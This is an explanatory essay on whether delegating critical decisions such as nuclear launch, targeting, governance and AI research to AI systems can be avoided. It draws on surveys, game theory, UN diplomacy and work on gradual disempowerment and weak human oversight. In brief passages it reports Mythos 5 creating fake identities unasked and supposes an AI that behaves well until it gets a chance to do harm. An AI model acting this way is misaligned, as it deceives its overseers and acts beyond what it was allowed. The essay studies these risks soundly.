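Experts surveyed by the RAND Corporation expected federal action to be much slower still. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy in early 2025 how desirable and how feasible 11 kinds of legal and policy measures would be. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views. The experts thought it unlikely that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, and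 they became more skeptical about the feasibility of most measures over the rounds.

The experts were most hopeful about voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and least hopeful about mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors. This is a problem for the checkpoints argument, because disclosure helps people notice a danger but does not force a company to stop. However, Romanosky and colleagues asked about feasibility as well as desirability, so a low rating does not mean that a measure would fail if a government adopted it. The survey was also small and took place well before the incidents of 2026. Illinois passed its audit requirement in July of that year, so mandatory audits have proved feasible in at least one state, although the first ones are still more than a year away.

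## Whether handing critical decisions to AI can be avoided

A dangerous AI would be easier to stop if people had never put it in charge of anything important. The digital-rights group EFF therefore wants to keep computers out of many grave decisions. It doesn't want algorithms to have the final say over whether to launch nuclear weapons, either in a first strike or in retaliation, or over whether a person goes free. In 2018 it advised armed forces not to use machine learning for choosing targets, firing weapons or most command and intelligence work.

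EFF illustrates the danger with a hypothetical model that has learned from its data that a country nearly always retaliates when someone fires missiles at it. The first time the model mistakes a flock of birds for missiles, it retaliates. A person in control of the launch might have recognised the birds. The example requires neither superintelligence nor a hostile motive, so a skeptic who doubts that AI will ever have either can still accept the advice.

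EFF also argues that AI does what people teach it to do. That looks too simple now that Mythos 5 has created fake identities nobody asked for, but if an AI might act unexpectedly, there is even more reason not to let it launch missiles.

It is less clear where people should draw the line. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use a scale with three levels. At level 1 a system achieves objectives that people set, at level 2 it can adapt to changes in its surroundings, and at level 3 it develops its own objectives. They argue that no AI should operate at level 3 without responsible human oversight, but they also think autonomous weapons at level 2 would threaten humanity's existence if nobody oversaw them. A ban on AI with its own objectives would therefore miss much of what worries EFF. It seems more useful to ask what a system controls and whether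 anyone can stop it.

### What "avoidable" means

Someone who calls delegation avoidable could mean any of these:

- Possible: nothing in physics or in the technology forces anyone to delegate.
- Reasonable alone: one company or country could refuse without unacceptable losses, even if its rivals delegated.
- Achievable together: everyone whose refusal matters could agree to refuse, and would keep to the agreement.

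EFF is right that it's possible to refuse to hand critical decisions to AI, but this doesn't show that it's reasonable for one party to refuse alone, or that everyone could manage to refuse together. Similarly, professional cyclists could all race without drugs and finish in much the same order, but a rider who gives them up alone may lose his job.

Preventing a catastrophe may require nearly everyone to refuse to hand critical decisions to AI. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. If eight of them kept AI out of the launch decision, the ninth could still start a war by mistake. If each country had a 95 per cent chance of keeping AI out, and their choices were independent, the chance that all nine would do so would be only 63 per cent. In practice their choices would affect one another, which could make restraint either more stable or less stable.

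### Two rivals

Suppose two hostile countries each decide whether a person must approve certain military actions or whether an AI may take them alone. The AI reacts faster, so a country that delegates gains an advantage over one that doesn't. In this table, the first number in each pair is what the outcome is worth to country A and the second is what it is worth to country B:

| | B keeps human approval | B delegates |
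|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps human approval, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 otherwise. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 otherwise. A therefore does better by delegating, whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both delegate and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would have got if neither had delegated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the race between AI companies that Jones describes.

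A country gains exactly 1 by delegating, whatever its rival does, so a reliable penalty above 1 makes restraint the better choice. With a penalty of 1.5, if A's rival is restrained, A gets 2.5 by delegating instead of 3 by restraining itself. If the rival delegates, A gets 0.5 by delegating instead of 1. If inspectors caught only one violation in four, the penalty would have to be above 4 to have the same effect. Violations may be harder to detect than missile silos, which inspectors can count from satellites, because whether a weapon waits for human approval may depend on one setting in its software.

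The countries may not need an outside penalty if they face the same choice repeatedly and each can see what the other did. Each could threaten to delegate forever if the other delegates once. A country that broke the agreement would then gain 1 immediately and lose 1 in every later round, so keeping the agreement is worthwhile if there is always at least an even chance of another round. The threat fails if the first country to delegate could win outright, because there would be no later rounds in which to punish it.

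Delegation also has drawbacks. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. If the harm to a country from errors like this exceeds 1, the country has a selfish reason to keep human approval, even without a treaty.

That reason is weaker when other people bear some of the damage. Suppose each country's AI causes 1.2 of damage on average, split equally between the two countries. A country that delegates bears only 0.6 of the damage from its own system, which is less than the 1 it gains, so both still delegate. Each also suffers 0.6 from the other's system and ends up with 0.8, instead of the 3 it would get if neither delegated.

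Errors can also change the kind of problem the countries face. If a fast AI is little use against a slow opponent, delegating alone might be worth only 2.5 instead of 4. Neither country would then want to delegate first, since 3 is better than 2.5, but each would still follow if the other did. A promise without a penalty changes nothing in the original table, but here it can be enough, even without inspectors, because neither country gains by breaking it as long as it trusts the other to keep it.

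### Who decides on a nuclear launch

The decision to launch nuclear weapons seems closer to the case where neither side wants to delegate first. A country whose submarines would survive an attack gains little by retaliating a few minutes sooner, while a false alarm could lead to its own destruction. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate the launch decision, now or in the future.

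Late in 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that AI should never have the power to decide to start a nuclear war. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, five years of unofficial talks between American and Chinese specialists helped lead to the agreement. The agreement has no inspectors or penalties, but it could still help if each side mainly needs to know that the other won't delegate first.

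The United Nations has had less success with the nuclear-armed countries. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries voted for the resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

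Some countries that did not support the resolution still say humans should be involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 US *Nuclear Posture Review* had already promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to the president's decision. The United States also opposed a milder resolution on military AI, saying it could lead to "a global governance regime" (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). India abstained in 2025 but told the UN in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons (The Tribune, *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI*).

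At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). These states seem willing to say that people should make launch decisions, but unwilling to let others hold them to that commitment.

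### What AI does before anyone decides

Even a government that kept its promise about launch decisions could use AI to help its leaders judge whether an attack was under way. Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that the room for human judgement was shrinking, "including in nuclear domain". He said AI was entering early warning, reconnaissance and intelligence work, and that it was hard to say at what point people would really lose control (ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026)). However, all five major nuclear powers have helped fund the institute's new centre on AI and security.

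Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that a person may not have enough time or information to challenge an AI's mistake. For example, a president might have ten minutes to respond to an AI's warning of incoming missiles. If the president's advisers got their information from the same AI, their second opinion would add little, and the president would have full legal authority to reject the warning but no independent reason to do so.

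Some nuclear experts think AI will inevitably enter parts of the launch system. PC Gamer's *I don't know what it means to have a Manhattan Project for AI* quotes Bob Latiff, a retired American general, who compares AI to electricity and expects it to find its way into everything. That need not be a disaster. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that some uses carry less risk, such as those with low stakes, time for human review and a way to isolate the system if it fails. Software that schedules repairs would probably qualify, unlike software that identifies incoming missiles. AI could even strengthen human control in some cases, and nuclear countries already make controlling access to their weapons a high priority.

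Leaders might also change their minds in a crisis. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes war games run by a researcher named Schneider. In many of them, players who feared losing contact with their forces wanted to automate nuclear retaliation completely. The games were short and stressful, and players rarely explained how the automation would work, so this is weak evidence of what a real president would do. But it suggests that a leader who expects to lose the power to give orders may value human approval much less than in peacetime.

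### Drones and cloning

Conventional weapons fit the prisoner's dilemma better. When an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, the drone can abort its mission or select a target autonomously. An army whose drones abort loses an advantage, but civilians suffer much of the harm when a drone selects a bad target.

Countries have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block any proposal (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots*, 2024). In November 2026, about 100 countries backed regulation of weapons with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that the meeting ended with a pledge to hold more discussions within two years. Activists say armies have already used drones that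 can strike without human help, but only in a few places.

Armies are also delegating more of the work that comes before a strike. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to combine intelligence and help with targeting and planning. A person can still approve each strike, but the software helps determine which targets that person considers.

Optimists can point to technologies that people did refuse. Scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, but nobody has credibly demonstrated cloning a human baby. However, cloning babies gives a country no military advantage over its rivals, so refusing was reasonable even for a country acting alone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The ban on gene-editing babies could survive this violation because it affected very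 few people, but a single violation of a ban on automated nuclear launch might start a nuclear war.

### Losing control without deciding to

In all these cases, someone makes a recognisable decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without anyone deciding to hand it over.

Their argument starts with why economies and governments serve people at all. People influence both openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but both also depend on people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for human labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate if a government treats them badly enough. If AI could do all this work, governments and companies would have much less reason to care what people want.

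Competition would push people to hand decisions to AI. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would decide more slowly than its rivals and might lose its customers to them. Countries would face similar pressure from other countries. Politicians might still pass every law, but they would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant. Each AI could do exactly what its user asked, so making individual systems obedient would not solve the problem.

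Damage in one area would not be easy to repair by relying on another, either. Suppose a government taxed the profits of AI companies and paid everyone an income. People would then rely for their income on a government that no longer depended on them.

Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could even lead to extinction, if businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford to live.

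The mechanism is plausible, but nobody knows how strong it would be. Kulveit and colleagues support it by comparing a government funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which has less reason to listen to its citizens. Norway has a great deal of oil money and is still a democracy. Its democratic institutions are older than its oil industry, which suggests that such institutions can survive when a government comes to depend somewhat less on its citizens economically. But Norway still needs its citizens to run the government, and an automated state would not.

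In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. People who feel threatened by AI may organise against it, possibly before the threat arrives, much as depositors can ruin a bank by expecting it to fail. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through. The prospect of resistance makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but Jedlička thinks the conflict could itself cause a major disruption.

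Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. So far people have managed to resist at least some uses of AI. Many American states now regulate AI companions, one of the examples in *Gradual Disempowerment*. But it is easier to pass a law about one kind of product than to limit how much officials and managers rely on AI.

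### Liability and slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in charge of high-stakes uses, largely because losing control is bad for business. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they draw on their study of about 50 cases of organisations using machine learning to make predictions about individuals, such as who will commit a crime. Most of these cases relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

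One reason for the delay is that complex systems fail in ways their makers don't expect. A tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly been detecting what doctors already knew.

Companies that take risks may also be penalised for them. Cruise, which deployed self-driving cars more aggressively than the cautious Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax attitude to safety, and the company had to sell it. Both companies suffered the kind of penalty that the two-player case requires. Regulators could withdraw a licence, and crashes were easy to trace to the company responsible.

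With social media, by contrast, competition from TikTok pushed other platforms to rely more on algorithms that choose what people see, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that harm from social media is much harder to trace to a particular product than a car crash is. Harm from gradual disempowerment would probably be hard to trace too, because no single event would show that a parliament had begun to rely too much on AI, and nobody would know whom to sue.

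The essay also leaves out military AI, where competition may be most intense and courts have the least power. So its argument is strong for hospitals and cars, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the two hostile countries.

Slow adoption alone doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues either, since they expect the change to be gradual. *AI is not normal technology* makes a related objection, that AI could affect society gradually at first and still be unlike any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that slow adoption supports their forecast about jobs, while their case on misuse is a separate argument for resilience.

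Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusted it with serious decisions. This should keep out obviously clumsy systems. But a good record also persuades people to delegate more, so the protection weakens as AI improves. An AI that behaved well while waiting for a chance to do harm would pass too, though they think developers can learn to detect deception.

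*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), written with people from the *AI 2027* side, recommends preventing AI from controlling critical systems on its own. The remaining disagreement between the two sides is mostly about whether competition will allow this.

### When approval becomes routine

EFF proposes keeping a human in control of critical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works as a general rule. They argue that requiring a person to approve every action an AI takes removes most of the benefit of automation. The person then either approves actions without scrutiny or loses out to a competitor with a less safe system.

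Checking AI decisions is hard to sustain when errors are rare. Suppose an official reviews 500 decisions a day, spending a minute on each, and the AI is wrong once in 1,000 decisions. The official works for more than eight hours a day and encounters one error every two days on average. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9 per cent of the time and would spend almost no time on the task.

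Experiments suggest that people do become less careful. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers carry out a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that it failed to point out, and some followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Greater autonomy may make this worse. Adewumi and colleagues cite research suggesting that people feel less in control as systems become more autonomous.

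A law that requires human oversight can hide the fact that the oversight does not work. An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology argues that if a regulator requires checks that people cannot reliably perform, the person in charge becomes a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for the system's faults. The company can then show that a human approved every decision, even though the approval did not prevent those faults.

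Formal authority is the legal right to reject the AI's advice. To have real control, a person also needs enough time, information that doesn't all come from the AI, and another way to get the work done. An official who rarely rejects the AI's advice doesn't necessarily lack real control, because the advice may simply be good. A better test is to plant some errors in the advice and count how many the official catches. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by inserting false images of weapons into the scans that staff examine.

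*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to expect chief executives to leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. If the description is accurate, AI could be a normal technology and still run companies in which people hold all the formal power.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods that don't require a person to approve each step. Designers can give an AI access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible, and have it stop automatically when something looks wrong. Stock exchanges adopted similar limits after automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden crash in 2010. This is still delegation, but people choose the limits in advance, when they have time to think. Such limits work less well for irreversible actions, such as launching a missile, where EFF's rule seems better.

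### What people have already handed over

Ordinary users are delegating quickly, and no rival is forcing them to. Fortune reported that OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December 2026. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts their users connect. CNA reported in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, Meta's competing agent, in a month and a half.

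These are not critical decisions, and anyone can disconnect an agent that buys the wrong item. The figures also leave out how many users let their agents act unchecked. But they show that convenience alone can lead people to delegate, which is how *Gradual Disempowerment* expects humans to gradually lose control.

Delegation has gone furthest in the development of AI itself, a field that matters much more. Infobae, citing a securities filing, reported that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If an engineer needed half an hour to check a day's code in 2024, checking a day's code with the same care would now take more than 22 hours. So engineers must be checking much of it less closely, or using AI to help check it.

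Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Kapoor and colleagues have evidence that AI still cannot replace researchers altogether. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Both findings could be right if Claude leads projects with well-defined goals while people decide which questions are worth asking.

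Anthropic could go back to having an engineer read every line of code. It would then develop AI more slowly than OpenAI, which would have no obligation to review its code this way.
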